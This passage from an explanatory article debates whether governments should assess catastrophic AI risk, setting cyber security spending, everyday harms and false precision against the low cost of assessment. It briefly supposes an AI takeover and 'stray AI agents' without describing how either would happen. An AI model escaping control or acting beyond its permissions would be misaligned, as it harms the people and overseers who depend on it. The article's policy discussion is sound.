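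Sceptics can also argue that spending on speculative dangers takes money away from dealing with familiar ones. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, says AI has exposed weaknesses left by years of neglecting basic protections. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Replacing old software might therefore prevent more harm than studying a hypothetical AI takeover. Other critics worry about everyday harms from AI. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the Delphi study, told TechTarget that a perfectly secure model could still be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire.

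A third complaint is false precision. A figure such as 21.5 percent looks like a measurement, but it is an average of widely differing opinions. Once the figure is on a matrix, a minister may forget where it came from.

Critics are right to object to precise estimates, but governments should respond by publishing ranges and explaining them rather than leaving the danger out of their assessments. A danger whose likelihood is unknown can't be assumed to be unlikely. The year 2000 bug supports both sides, since bad forecasts about embedded chips probably led to wasted money, but better assessment would have corrected those forecasts sooner.

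Assessment also costs little compared with a large safety programme. A staff of 25, the size of the Watch Committee's, would cost £3.75 million a year if each person cost £150,000. That is a little over half of what the Met Office's space weather centre received in 2025–26. Basic cyber security would remain a good investment, since it can stop both hackers and stray AI agents, but a government couldn't use it to find out what a developer's unreleased model had done in a test.

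People who are optimistic about AI have their own reason to want an early assessment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* that after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the public would demand that governments shut AI down, and trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted.
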